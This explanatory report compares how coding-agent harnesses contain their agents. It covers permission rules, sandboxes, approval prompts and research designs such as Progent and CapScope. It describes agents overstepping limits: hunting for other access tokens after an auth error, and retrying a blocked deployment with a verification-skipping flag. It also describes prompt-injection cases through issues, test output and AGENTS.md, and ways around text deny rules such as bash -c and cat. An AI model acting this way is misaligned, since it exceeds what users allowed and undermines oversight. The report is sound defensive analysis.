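# How open-source AI agent tools contain their agents, compared with what researchers propose

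## What a coding agent does on a computer and what containment means

A coding agent is a large language model connected to a computer so that it can carry out software work. It reads a project's files, edits them, runs commands in a terminal and fetches material from the network, often for dozens of steps without human input. The model only produces text. A second program, the harness, gives the model its tools, controls which of its requests may run and passes the results back. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), which examines the source code of eleven harnesses, describes an agent as a model plus a harness. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists the harness's components, including tools, memory, permission boundaries and sandboxes (limits that the operating system enforces on files, network and processes).

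Containment is whatever keeps an agent's effects on the machine, and on everything the machine can reach, within limits the user would accept. A developer's account on an ordinary laptop can usually read private keys, push code to shared repositories and delete the home directory. An agent the developer starts can do the same unless something restricts its rights.

### The loop

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, divide an agent's work into five stages. The harness assembles a context: instructions, parts of the repository, the conversation so far, descriptions of the tools. The model plans an action. The harness authorises the request or refuses it, then executes it, and the outcome goes into the context for the next turn. In pseudocode:

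```
messages = [instructions, task]
repeat:
    reply = model(messages)
    add reply to messages
    if reply contains no tool call: stop
    for each tool call in reply:
        if the harness allows it:
            result = run(call)
        else:
            result = "refused"
        add result to messages
```

A tool call is the model's request that the harness do something, such as run a command or edit a file. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research tool from Princeton and Stanford, implements the whole cycle in about 100 lines of Python, with the shell as its only tool and no permission check unless the user turns one on. OpenAI's Codex CLI runs essentially the same cycle but has about 1.1 million lines of Rust. Barbaste and colleagues found that most of the extra code in production harnesses has little to do with finishing tasks and instead supports things like safety, user experience and extensions.

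The line that runs the call doesn't show whose permissions the command gets. The simplest design gives it all the permissions of the person who started the agent, as Pi, a deliberately minimal harness, does for its built-in tools. In the refusal branch, the model receives the refusal as text and can then propose a different command with the same effect. Tool output is added to the same list of messages as the user's instructions, and the model has no reliable way to tell a sentence its user wrote from one that a stranger left in a file.

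A harness is a finished program that a developer works inside, while an orchestration framework such as LangGraph or CrewAI is a library that a developer imports to build an agent. People often confuse the two. The difference matters for containment mainly because a harness comes with its maker's defaults for what may run, whereas someone building on a framework has to make those choices and may forget to. Barbaste and colleagues examined eleven harnesses, totaling roughly four million lines of code, and found no general-purpose framework in any of their runtimes. The distinction has become less clear in 2026, as LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, now ships a harness called Deep Agents, and several makers publish their harnesses as importable libraries.

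### Fixing a failing test

Suppose a developer tells an agent that a date-parsing test fails, points it to an issue on GitHub and asks for a fix. This routine task has seven points where a control can act.

1. The harness starts up in the project folder and loads whatever instructions and settings the repository supplies. Some harnesses first check whether the user trusts the project. Pi loads extensions and other configuration only from trusted folders, but reads the repository's instruction files regardless.

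2. The agent reads the issue. On a public repository anybody can write one. Zhu and colleagues cite a case in which text planted in issue titles led an agent to run shell commands, in a copy of the workflow that the coding tool Cline used to sort its incoming issues. A control here can filter the text, label it as untrusted, or keep it away from the model that acts.

3. The model concludes that a package is missing and proposes to install it. Now the harness can consult a permission rule, put an approval prompt to the user, or send the proposal to a second model for review. In Claude Code's auto mode, where a second model reviews actions, the default policy makes an exception for packages that the project already declares. A package the model has thought of by itself gets no such pass.

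4. The install runs. Many package managers let a package execute scripts of its own during installation, and at that point the coding model has no part in what happens. Only a limit on the running process still helps, and it can't simply cut off the network, because the install needs it.

5. The agent edits some files and runs the tests. A test is a program, so permission to run the tests amounts to permission to run whatever the agent has just written into them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a partial answer: on entering that mode, the harness drops the user's blanket approvals for script interpreters and package-manager run commands, so that such calls go to the reviewer. Edits inside the project folder still pass without review, on the reasoning that version control makes them easy to inspect.

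6. The test output returns to the model. It may contain text from the new package or from a file that the tests opened, which makes it a second entrance for planted instructions.

7. The agent commits the fix and opens a pull request, where a person may look at it. Or may not. In Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index*, which tracks the public traces that agents leave on GitHub, 56 percent of a sample of 268 merged agent pull requests had no human reviewer. The sample covered repositories owned by organisations or with at least ten stars, in August 2026.

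A check on the text of a command happens at the third and fifth steps, before the command runs. It can't control what an install script or a test then does on the machine. A list of approved commands can therefore give less protection than it appears to, and harnesses designed for serious containment tend to both check commands and restrict what they can do while running.

### Why an agent does harm

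Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The first is overeagerness, where the agent understands the goal and tries to help but goes further than the user would allow. The company logs such incidents internally. In one, an agent hit an authentication error and, without asking, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. In another, a pre-check blocked a deployment and the agent retried with a flag that skips verification. The agent with the failing test would be overeager if it found a stray database password and used it because the test needed a database.

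The second is an honest mistake about what an action will affect, such as assuming that a branch is the agent's own or that a database colleagues share is only for tests. The third is prompt injection, where someone plants instructions in a file, web page or tool result and the agent follows them instead of its user. The fourth is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. At the time of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that it did not see this in practice, though it tests each model for it.

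The lines between these causes are blurry. Anthropic's log includes an agent that deleted remote branches after misinterpreting an instruction. The company counts this as overeagerness, although it sounds like an honest mistake. The log also covers only sessions by Anthropic's own staff, and it shows that these things happen but not how often. Separating the causes is still useful because controls differ in which ones they address. A filter for planted instructions does nothing about an agent that searches for tokens unprompted. Anthropic points out that blocking the action works whatever the cause, but something must first recognise the action as dangerous. A sandbox doesn't need to recognise danger, but it doesn't prevent harm within its limits, such as a bad edit to a file the agent is allowed to change.

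Injection has more entrances than the GitHub issue. Zhu and colleagues sort the attack surfaces of a harness by what the attacker controls:

- the repository and its workflow files;
- instruction files and skills (reusable packages of instructions);
- the descriptions of tools;
- stored knowledge and memory;
- external services and software dependencies;
- the user's own input.

A poisoned dependency does not fit Anthropic's scheme well. The agent installs a package that a careful developer might have chosen, and the install script steals the keys without anyone deceiving the model with words. The harness can also be at fault, in ways that supervising the model would not prevent. Zhu and colleagues mention an investigation which reported that ZCode, another coding agent, had uploaded snapshots of users' workspaces, including their Git history.

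### Asking and enforcing

Some controls stop the agent until somebody answers a question, and they are only as good as the answer. Others are enforced without an answer from the user. In practice, some controls of each kind depend on a language model's judgment, which can be wrong and which an attacker can try to influence, while others depend on something fixed in advance.

| | No model judges the action | A model judges the action |
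|---|---|---|
| The user has to answer | A permission rule set to "ask"; OpenCode's pause for the user after three identical tool calls in a row | OpenHands, where the agent can rate the risk of its own action and a high rating brings up a prompt |
| The harness or operating system blocks the action | Codex CLI's sandbox; Hermes's ban on twelve patterns of command, such as deleting the whole file system, which holds even with prompts switched off | Claude Code's auto mode and Codex CLI's Guardian, in which a separate model call can block the action |

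Plain instructions to the model don't belong in the table, because they can't stop a model that proceeds anyway. They may well help, though. A harness can include an instruction in the context not to read private keys, or attach a warning to a tool result that looks like an injection, as Claude Code's auto mode does.

Only the bottom left cell is containment in the strict sense, but the other cells are still useful. Fixed limits are blunt. A sandbox that lets the agent push to GitHub allows the pushes the user would have stopped along with the ones the user wanted. Enforcement also sometimes fails. Zhu and colleagues note that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported failures of network isolation during cybersecurity evaluations. Pi's maintainers ship no sandbox and leave isolation to extensions. They argue in their documentation that a partial sandbox inside the harness "would be easy to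 misunderstand as a security boundary." Their concern is fair, but a user who installs no extension has no boundary at all.

### The tools

This report compares thirteen open-source tools, ranging from Pi, which gives its model four tools by default, to Codex CLI, with the proprietary Claude Code. Claude Code is included partly because the open-source tools copy it. Codex CLI copies its names for hooks (user-supplied scripts that run at set moments, such as before a tool call) almost word for word, and OpenHands reads its plugin format. Claude Code also accounts for 180.6 million of the 217.7 million commits and pull requests that Amplifying attributes to agents, although the count is an estimate and excludes private work. Outsiders know its internals largely from source code that became public by accident in March 2026, so details may have changed since.

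GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow, are the usual measure of popularity. Five of the counts below come from Star History's pages *openai/codex*, *anthropics/claude-code* and *NousResearch/hermes-agent*, and Trendshift's pages *anomalyco/opencode* and *Aider-AI/aider*. Agentic AI's *AI Coding Agents* lists the licences of Cline, Goose and Pi. For Goose, Barbaste and colleagues reported about 29,000 stars in July, while the directory *Coding agent products (IDEs, CLIs, full suites)* lists 50,000.

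| Tool | Maker | Licence | Rough popularity in 2026 | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | Nous Research | MIT | 258,000 stars (October) | Star History |
| OpenCode | Anomaly | MIT | 223,000 stars (October) | Trendshift |
| DeepSeek Harness | DeepSeek | MIT | 205,000 stars (August) | Zhu and colleagues |
| Claude Code | Anthropic | Proprietary | 155,000 stars (November) | Star History |
| Codex CLI | OpenAI | Apache 2.0 | 136,000 stars (November) | Star History |
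| Gemini CLI | Google | Apache 2.0 | 105,000 stars (July) | Barbaste and colleagues |
| Pi | earendil-works | MIT | 100,000 stars (August) | Zhu and colleagues |
| Cline | Cline Bot | Apache 2.0 | 64,000 stars (July) | Barbaste and colleagues |
| OpenHands | OpenHands | Open source | At least 62,000 stars | Zhu and colleagues |
| Aider | Paul Gauthier and community | Apache 2.0 | 50,000 stars | Trendshift |
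| Goose | Block, now Linux Foundation | Apache 2.0 | 29,000 to 50,000 stars | Two differing counts |
| Qwen Code | Alibaba | Open source, fork of Gemini CLI | 27,000 stars (August) | Zhu and colleagues |
| Mistral Vibe | Mistral AI | Open source | 38,000 public commits | Amplifying |

Unlike the other open tools, OpenClaw, the thirteenth, is a personal assistant that people reach through WhatsApp, Slack and about twenty other messaging services. It has no code editor of its own and hands coding jobs to other agents. It is relevant to containment because it runs continuously and receives messages from outside.

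Stars are a poor guide to use. Pi and Gemini CLI had nearly the same number in the summer, yet Amplifying records 4.5 million weekly downloads of Pi from the npm package registry and 364,000 of Gemini CLI. DeepSeek Harness collected 124,089 stars within three days of its release on 13 August, according to noze's *DeepSeek Harness* (2026), before many people could have done much work with it. People did go on to use it, and Amplifying's *DeepSeek Harness* repeats DeepSeek's figure of 1.54 million daily users in early November, which includes work other than coding.

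Most of these projects are under active development. In October 2026, Pi reached version 1.0, OpenCode offered users an upgrade to a second major version, and Codex CLI and Mistral Vibe put out new releases. Aider is the clearest exception, as its last stable release came in February and new architectural work has moved to a community fork.

Gemini CLI stopped working on 18 June 2026 for the free individual tier and for Google AI Pro and Ultra subscribers, who can no longer log in with a Google account, according to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*. Google points them to Antigravity CLI, whose source code it has not published. Companies with Standard or Enterprise licences keep their access. Anyone with a paid API key can also still use the tool, including individuals who pay by use, as Google explained in The Register's *Bye-bye, Gemini CLI; Google's gone and swapped you for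 a closed-source AI*. The repository stays open under the same licence, and ClawdBytes (2026) quotes the product manager, Dmitry Lyalin, promising new models and security fixes "for our enterprise customers." Gemini CLI's controls are therefore still in use, though by a narrower group than one would expect from its star count, and Alibaba's users run a fork of the same code in Qwen Code.

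## Permission rules that decide which commands run

A permission rule is a written instruction to the harness to allow a kind of tool call, forbid it or ask the user about it. The idea behind such rules goes back to at least 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder argued that every program should run with only the privileges its job needs, and that access should be denied unless explicitly granted. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) quotes both principles and points out that coding agents usually start instead with all of their user's access, which the rules then restrict.

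### One command, two matchers

Suppose the failing date test belongs to a JavaScript project and the agent proposes `npm run test -- dates`. `npm run test` runs whatever command the project's `package.json` file lists under "test" and passes it any words after the double dash.

Codex CLI keeps its rules in Starlark, a Python-like language whose evaluation has no side effects. Each rule describes how a command begins. The pattern below comes from *Execution Policy Rules in Codex CLI* (2026), a third-party guide, and the two lists of test examples are illustrative:

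```
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["npm", ["test", "run"]],
    decision = "allow",
    match = ["npm test", "npm run lint"],
    not_match = ["npm install"],
)
```

1. At startup Codex loads the rule files and checks each rule against its own examples. The commands under `match` have to fit the pattern and those under `not_match` must not, so a mistake in the pattern shows up before any agent runs.
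2. It splits the proposed command into words: `npm`, `run`, `test`, `--`, `dates`.
3. It compares the words with the pattern from the left. The first must be `npm` and the second either `test` or `run`. The pattern ends there, so the rule matches and Codex ignores the remaining words.
4. If several rules match, the strictest decision wins: `forbidden` beats `prompt`, and `prompt` beats `allow`.

Only one rule matches here, so Codex runs the test without asking. It would also run `npm run deploy` without asking, if the project had a script of that name, because the rule doesn't check the third word. For commands that match no rule, Codex relies on two general settings. UT Austin's course slides *Permissions and sandboxing* describe them as an approval policy, which determines when Codex must ask, and a sandbox mode, which determines what commands can access.

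With its default settings, OpenCode would run the same command without prompting the user. A user can add a rule that makes OpenCode prompt before running any shell command, as in the first example in OpenCode's *Permissions*.

1. A scanner parses the line and extracts every command in it, so that `npm run test && git push` counts as two. If it meets syntax that it can't safely analyse, it returns an error and nothing runs.
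2. OpenCode works out, as best it can, which directories the command would touch, and checks any outside the project against a separate `external_directory` rule.
3. It compares the text of each command with wildcard patterns such as `git status *`, and the last matching rule wins. One denied command blocks the whole line. Failing that, one "ask" brings up a prompt.
4. The user answers "once", "always" or "reject".

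When a user answers "always" to a permission request, OpenCode has to decide which later commands the approval covers. Approving only the exact text would save the user very little, and approving everything that begins with `npm` would be reckless. OpenCode uses a table of about 130 entries that gives the number of words that define each common command: 1 for `rm`, 2 for `git`, 2 for `npm`, 3 for `npm run`. A language model generated the table, and OpenCode's source code includes the prompt used. OpenCode applies the longest entry that matches the beginning of the command. For `npm run test -- dates`, that entry is `npm run`, with a value of 3, so OpenCode saves the rule `npm run test *`. Later, `npm run test -- parser` is allowed, while `npm run deploy` needs a new approval.

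That is tighter than the Codex rule above, but the table does much worse with short commands. The entry for `rm` is 1, so answering "always" to the deletion of one file creates the rule `rm *`. In the commit that introduced the table, the function kept the whole command for programs missing from the table, but the accompanying test checked for only the first word.

Codex has no such table. *AI 编程官方教程中文版*, a Chinese translation of OpenAI's documentation, says that Codex writes an approved command into the user's own rule file and may suggest a prefix to save. It advises users to review the prefix carefully before accepting it.

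The tools also differ in how they resolve conflicts between rules. Codex always applies the strictest matching rule, so nobody can lift a prohibition by accident, but a user who sets all `git` commands to prompt can't then exempt `git status`. OpenCode applies the last matching rule, which makes exceptions easy, but a broad "allow" written below a "deny" for `git push` cancels the denial. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask, then allow, so the strictest match wins, as in Codex.

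### What the text of a command leaves out

Both matchers approve a command based on its text, but the command's effect also depends on things that neither matcher examines. For `npm run test`, these include `package.json` and the tests. The agent can edit both, so an allowed command can have almost any effect. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) gives the example of pytest, a Python test runner, which imports the project's modules and so executes their code.

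The reverse problem is that a shell offers many ways to write the same action. The UT Austin slides give examples for Claude Code. A deny rule for commands beginning with `rm -rf` doesn't stop `bash -c 'rm -rf …'` or a script that deletes the same files. A deny rule on reading `~/.ssh` stops the harness's own file reader but not `cat` in the shell. A file name inside the project can also be a symbolic link to a payroll folder outside it, so a check has to resolve the link before comparing paths.

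Better parsing helps only with the second problem. Hermes undoes quoting tricks before it matches a command, and OpenCode's scanner refuses commands it can't analyse, but neither technique shows what a program will do once it starts. No general method can predict from a program's text whether it will ever perform a given action, and a harness that matches `npm run test` has only the program's name. Rules are good at catching accidents, and the slides describe deny patterns as guardrails for that purpose. The instructor, whose own settings approve every shell command, relies on about twenty deny patterns and a habit of committing and pushing everything that matters.

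### Where each tool starts

Barbaste and colleagues read the permission code of most of these tools in July. The table combines their findings with the tools' documentation.

| Tool | Starting position | How the user changes it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode 2 | Allows everything except reads of `.env` files, which it asks about | Ordered rules, for all agents or for one |
| Gemini CLI | Asks about tool calls one by one | Three other modes: read-only planning, automatic edits, and full auto-approve |
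| Mistral Vibe | Runs read-only commands such as `ls`, asks about others | Agent profiles, from read-only to full auto-approve |
| Claude Code | Asks before shell commands and file edits | Allow, ask and deny rules |
| Hermes | Checks commands against 47 dangerous patterns | User deny patterns; auto-approve mode, except for twelve patterns |
| Aider | Asks for confirmation | One flag that answers yes |
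| Pi | Runs everything | Extensions |

OpenCode's default permissions became looser in version 2. Version 1 allowed most actions inside the project, asked before touching anything outside it and, according to OpenCode's documentation, refused to read `.env` files, where developers often keep passwords. Version 2 lets the agent read and edit files outside the project without asking. Its permission actions no longer include a pause after three identical tool calls. An "always" answer is now stored for the project, whereas in version 1 it expired at the end of the session. The engine still asks when no rule matches, but the first rule in the default policy matches everything, so that fallback never applies by default. Version 1 now offers its users the upgrade, according to OpenCode's *Changelog*, so many of them will get the looser defaults without choosing them.

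Hermes also allows a lot, but it protects its short list unusually well. The list's twelve patterns cover destructive actions such as formatting a disk or writing directly to a storage device. The harness reads the auto-approve setting only at startup, so that a malicious skill can't switch it on later. Hermes doesn't check commands inside a container against its longer list of 47 patterns unless the container can access a folder on the host.

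In Mistral Vibe, what an agent may do depends mainly on the profile it runs under. The planning and chat profiles are read-only, and the accept-edits profile is labeled "destructive". Individual tools can be stricter than the profile. For example, the file-writing tool always asks before writing to a `.env` file. Aider's permission system is much simpler. According to openoxide, all of its permission checks go through one confirmation function, and it has no rule language or stored rules. Some prompts are marked so that the user must answer them even when the yes flag is on.

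Pi's maintainers ship almost no rules because users might mistake a partial check for a real boundary, which is also why they ship no sandbox. They add that nothing in Pi could protect against injection through instruction files. Users can write their own rules as extensions. Pi passes every proposed tool call to any installed extension, which can change the arguments or block the call. An example extension of about 80 lines asks the user before Pi runs `rm -rf`, `sudo` or `chmod 777`.

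This argument against text rules is strong when the rules are meant to stop attackers, for the reasons in the previous section, but weaker when they are meant to prevent accidents. An agent that runs `rm -rf` on the wrong directory isn't trying to evade the rules, so a dozen patterns like those in Hermes would stop the worst cases without being mistaken for a sandbox.

### Trusting a repository's own settings

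Rules can also come from the repository. This is convenient for a team, but a stranger's repository could include a rule that allows `bash`, which would approve an attack in advance. Project trust guards against this by having the harness load the repository's configuration only after the user has accepted the folder. *Codex CLI Execution Policy Rules* (2026) explains that Codex loads project rules only for trusted projects and then merges them with the user's own. The strictest decision wins, so a trusted project can't override the user's prohibitions, but it can still remove the approval prompt for commands that no other rule covers.

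Pi records trust decisions by folder, and a folder without one inherits the decision of its nearest parent. Someone who trusts `~/code` therefore also trusts any repository they later clone into it. Unlike Pi, Gemini CLI also applies its trust check to the repository's instruction files. According to OpenCode's documentation, an organisation can set policies that override whatever a repository would allow.

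The weakness of all these schemes is that the user gives one answer for the whole folder, often when first opening it, when they know least about what it contains. The answer also doesn't apply to text that arrives later, such as in an issue or in test output.

### Rights that last for one task

Most of these rules stay in effect after the task that prompted them ends. Claude Code keeps an approved shell command permanently for that project directory, and Codex saves it in the user's personal file, which applies to every project. If a user approves `git push` to publish a release, the agent can later use it to push a typo fix without asking again. Researchers have tried to limit permissions to the current task.

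Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built a policy language for this. A policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments:

```
allow read_emails    when { recent == 20 }
allow send_slack_msg when { to == "alice" }
```

For each tool call, Progent checks the rules for that tool, starting with those that forbid calls, and applies the first rule whose conditions are met. If no rule applies, it blocks the call by default, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

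Nobody would write such a policy by hand for every request, so a language model drafts it from the user's task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. The danger is that injected text will talk this model into granting new rights. Progent guards against it with a proof. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. A change from P to P′ is a narrowing if A(P′) ⊆ A(P). For any one tool, write Φ_P(v) for the statement that arguments v meet no forbidding condition and at least one allowing condition. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can hold, then checks for every tool that

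∀v: Φ_P′(v) ⇒ Φ_P(v).

Progent applies a change at once if it only narrows the agent's rights. It treats any other change as an expansion that needs approval, so the agent's rights can only shrink between approvals.

In the paper's running example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list requires reading recent mail and posting a summary on Slack, so the policy has to expand. Once the agent finds the user's Slack name, the policy narrows to allow Slack messages only to that name. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if this instruction leads the policy model to add the right to send email, the solver classifies the change as an expansion, which somebody has to approve.

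Shi, He and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which assistants do banking, travel and office tasks while exposed to planted text meant to redirect them. With gpt-4o, by now an old model, Progent cut the attack success rate (the share of checks in which the attacker's intended effect occurred) from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. On a second benchmark, ASB, it cut the rate from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. The agents still completed about as many tasks as without Progent.

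In both experiments the researchers accepted every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the results measure how well gpt-4o writes policies and don't test the proof. It did rather well, since a policy drafted once from the user's request and never changed cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5 percent. The rate was zero when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, though that person was the researchers' idea of a careful user.

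It's also unclear how much of this carries over to coding. The benchmark's tools have separate arguments, such as a recipient, but a shell takes one string, so a condition on it is a text pattern again. The team connected Progent to OpenHands through a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers, which are external programs that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol. They concede that a proxy can't cover an agent's built-in tools, and a coding agent's shell is usually built in.

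### Separate rights for each sub-agent

Bouras and colleagues designed CapScope specifically for coding harnesses in which a main agent hands parts of the work to sub-agents. CapScope gives each of them different rights. In OpenCode, by contrast, a custom sub-agent has whatever rights its own configuration grants, even if its parent has fewer.

1. Before the agent opens any file, a model reads the user's request and the names of the project's files, and predicts what the whole task will need. Ordinary code checks the prediction and freezes it as a ceiling for the session.
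2. Each right is a pair Cap[e, φ], where e is read, write or execute and φ is a test on the arguments. For a file, φ may require that the path, with links resolved, lies under `src/`. For a command, it may require that the words begin with `pytest`. CapScope checks each part of a compound command separately.
3. When the main agent delegates a job, it requests rights for the sub-agent. CapScope grants a right c′ only if the ceiling contains some c with the same effect and a scope at least as wide, meaning that φ′(a) ⇒ φ(a) for all arguments a.
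4. Before every tool call, it looks up the rights of the agent that made the call and blocks anything they don't cover.

In the paper's example, one sub-agent runs the tests and another edits the source. A poisoned test prints an official-looking notice that a signing key has changed and should be replaced in `src/auth/keys.py` with a value the attacker knows. A deny list would not block an edit to an ordinary source file, and a single policy for the whole task has to permit such edits because the repair needs them. Under CapScope, the sub-agent that reads the notice has no write permission, so it can't replace the key.

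The researchers planted instructions of this kind in five places (the README, the instruction file `AGENTS.md`, a skill, a source comment and test output) across five small Python repairs. They ran every combination three times under each of four policies, 300 runs in all, with the model qwen3.5-flash.

| Policy | Attack took effect | Repair completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
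| Fixed deny list for every task | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| Policy for this task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

In the 75 runs of CapScope, which is an extension to Pi, the model proposed the attacker's action 34 times, so the protection came mostly from the permission check. The deny list, which covered `.env` files, SSH keys, `rm -rf`, `sudo` and `curl`, had almost no effect. This seems to support the position of Pi's maintainers, but the researchers chose attacks that look like normal work, which a deny list can't catch. In a broader test, Zhu and colleagues found that deny lists reduce attacks.

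All three successful attacks on CapScope came through `AGENTS.md`, which the harness loads automatically. Bouras and colleagues attribute them to permissions broader than the job required, or to injected text that influenced which permissions the main agent requested for its helpers.

CapScope doesn't solve the problem of matching commands by their text either. It strips redirections from a command before matching it, so a permitted `grep` whose output goes into a source file would seem to pass, even for an agent without write permission. `pytest` still executes whatever code the project contains. The researchers rely on a sandbox to handle both cases. They tested the design on five tiny repairs with one inexpensive model, which is little evidence of how it would handle a long refactoring, where it's much harder to foresee what the task will need.

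### Testing whether a permission is needed

*Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts with instruction files such as `AGENTS.md`, the "rules" in its title, which can tell an agent to do things that require permissions. It then runs experiments to find out whether the task needs those permissions.

Suppose the task is to rename a function, and the instruction file adds that the agent must first upload an archive to some server. A language model translates the file into separate permissions: read the archive, run the upload program, connect to the server. Aletheia runs the task once in a sandbox that grants all of them, then once more for each permission with only that one removed, always from the same starting state and with the instruction file unchanged. Write C for the full configuration and Y for the code it produces, and C⁻ᵖ and Y⁻ᵖ for the same without permission p. Then p is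 unnecessary if

Pass(Y) ∧ Pass(Y⁻ᵖ) ∧ A(C⁻ᵖ) ⊊ A(C),

that is, if the code passes the functional tests both times and the removal really did reduce what the agent could reach. That last condition matters because permissions overlap. Removing the right to read one file changes nothing if another permission covers its folder. One unnecessary permission is enough for Aletheia to flag the file as suspicious.

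It flagged all 314 malicious instruction files in the test and 3 of 85 harmless ones, at an average of 44 seconds and 22 US cents per file. The result is impressive, but the test was easier than it looks because every file was tested on the same task, renaming one function. That task needs hardly any permissions, so almost any suspicious request stands out. A deployment guide that legitimately asks for network access would also be flagged. Shi, Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and treat a flag as a sign that a file asks for more than the task needs, which may be innocent.

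### The price of a tailored policy

Unlike the rules in released tools, those in CapScope and Progent expire, so forgotten approvals can't accumulate. CapScope's upper limit on permissions ends with the session, while Progent's policy applies to a single request and becomes stricter as the agent learns more.

CapScope's first drawback is that it more than doubled the mean length of a run, although the median was 208 seconds and five runs that reached the 15-minute limit raised the mean. The check itself takes little time. Much of the delay seems to come from how the model reacts to refusals. In 27 of the 34 runs where it tried the attacker's action, it tried more than once. A user watching the run could have stopped it after the first attempt.

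Wrong predictions cause more trouble. Of CapScope's seven failed repairs, two failed because the initial prediction left out the right to edit the source. In two others, the sub-agent that ran the tests found the correct fix but couldn't apply it, and the main agent never passed it to the sub-agent that could. The other three had working code when time ran out. An interactive tool could let the user grant a missing right, which would avoid the failure but add another prompt. Progent needed approval for only 6 percent of its policy updates, but that figure is for office tasks whose needs are fairly easy to state. Nobody has measured how often users would need to give approval during a day of ordinary programming. Bouras and colleagues turned approvals off for their experiment.

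The remaining option is to write policies by hand, which can work very well. Hand-written rules brought Progent's attack rate on ASB to zero. But whoever writes the rules must know in advance which tools each job should use. A developer who wants a date test fixed usually doesn't know that, and it is quicker to type a broad rule like `npm run *`.

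## Approval prompts and how people answer them

When a tool call falls under an "ask" rule, the harness pauses the agent and asks the user whether to allow the call. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reports such prompts in 15 of 21 production agent systems and notes that a single job, such as refactoring a login module, can produce dozens.

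### What an answer saves

A prompt usually shows the proposed action and little else. According to OpenOxide's *Approval Flow*, Aider prints the command, file path or web address above a yes-or-no question, and the default answer is usually yes. The user therefore has to judge a command by its text, which is similar to how permission rules work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that uninformative prompts, such as one for `python3 setup.py`, contributed to 31 of them.

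How much an approval covers depends on the tool and on which option the user picks. The Codex column below is based on the unofficial documentation on Mintlify, and the OpenCode column is based on the project's own documentation.

| Answer | Codex CLI | OpenCode 2 | Aider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | This operation | This request | This question |
| For longer | Identical operations, until Codex restarts | Not offered | "All" accepts the rest of a batch |
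| Always | Similar commands, in later sessions too | Whatever pattern the tool proposes, in this project | Only through the yes flag |
| No | The agent gets an error and may try another way | Also rejects every other request waiting in the session | Can hold for the rest of the session |

Answering "Always" to an OpenCode prompt can approve more than the commands that match a shell prefix such as `rm *`. For some tools, the proposed pattern is just `*`, which approves every later use of that tool.

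Denying a request can leave unclear how much the user wants to rule out. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners, one of whom had refused several requests from Codex while debugging. The agent eventually stopped asking and kept working, and the user couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest that tools separate two meanings of "deny". A user who refuses to let the agent read a password file may be ruling out only that file, or any solution that needs the password.

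### When nobody is there to answer

When an agent runs in a script or overnight, no user is there to approve its actions, so the harness needs an answer set in advance. In version 1, OpenCode's `run` command refused every request for approval. A contributor, radical-beard, reported users' complaints that the agent would list a directory and then quit, and proposed that the command approve such requests instead. In version 2, the `--auto` flag makes OpenCode answer "once" to each request, which approves it without saving the approval. OpenCode still enforces deny rules when the flag is on.

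OpenAI's *Command line options* recommends setting Codex's approvals to `never` for runs without a user. Codex then does what it can within its sandbox and never asks to go beyond it. With its yes flag, Aider accepts new files but answers no to shell commands. When Claude Code runs unattended in auto mode, it ends the process after the model reviewer has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in total, because there is no user to ask.

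Refusing every request is the safest of these policies, but it made OpenCode's command useless for some ordinary work, and the obvious fix was to approve every request. Codex can avoid both policies if the user has left the sandbox on.

### How often users say yes

Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article reported 93 percent. However, users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval.

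Most requests are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approved 713 of 720 requests in an illustrative snapshot of the company's internal use. The 97 percent approval rate alone therefore can't show that many people click without thinking, though Anthropic takes it as a sign that they do.

Many users avoid the prompts by writing "allow" rules, which approve shell commands in advance. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written such a rule by hand, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It adds that 5 percent allow any shell command and another 43 percent allow a whole interpreter, such as Python or Node, which gives the agent much the same freedom. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users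 or only of those who wrote rules. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule gave the agent free use of the shell. If they are shares of those who wrote rules, about half did.

Many users also skip the prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, and 62 percent of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Automatic approval contributed to the problem in 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. Those reports come from people who had problems, so they can't be used to estimate how often bypass mode leads to problems.

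Some OpenAI staff do the same. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of Codex users inside the company allowed every command beginning with `python`. In Codex, such a rule removes both the prompt and the sandbox for those commands. One configuration file always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which lets the agent start a second copy of Codex with neither prompts nor a sandbox. These users weren't prompted at every step, because the sandbox let 9,280 of 10,000 actions in the same snapshot run without a prompt.

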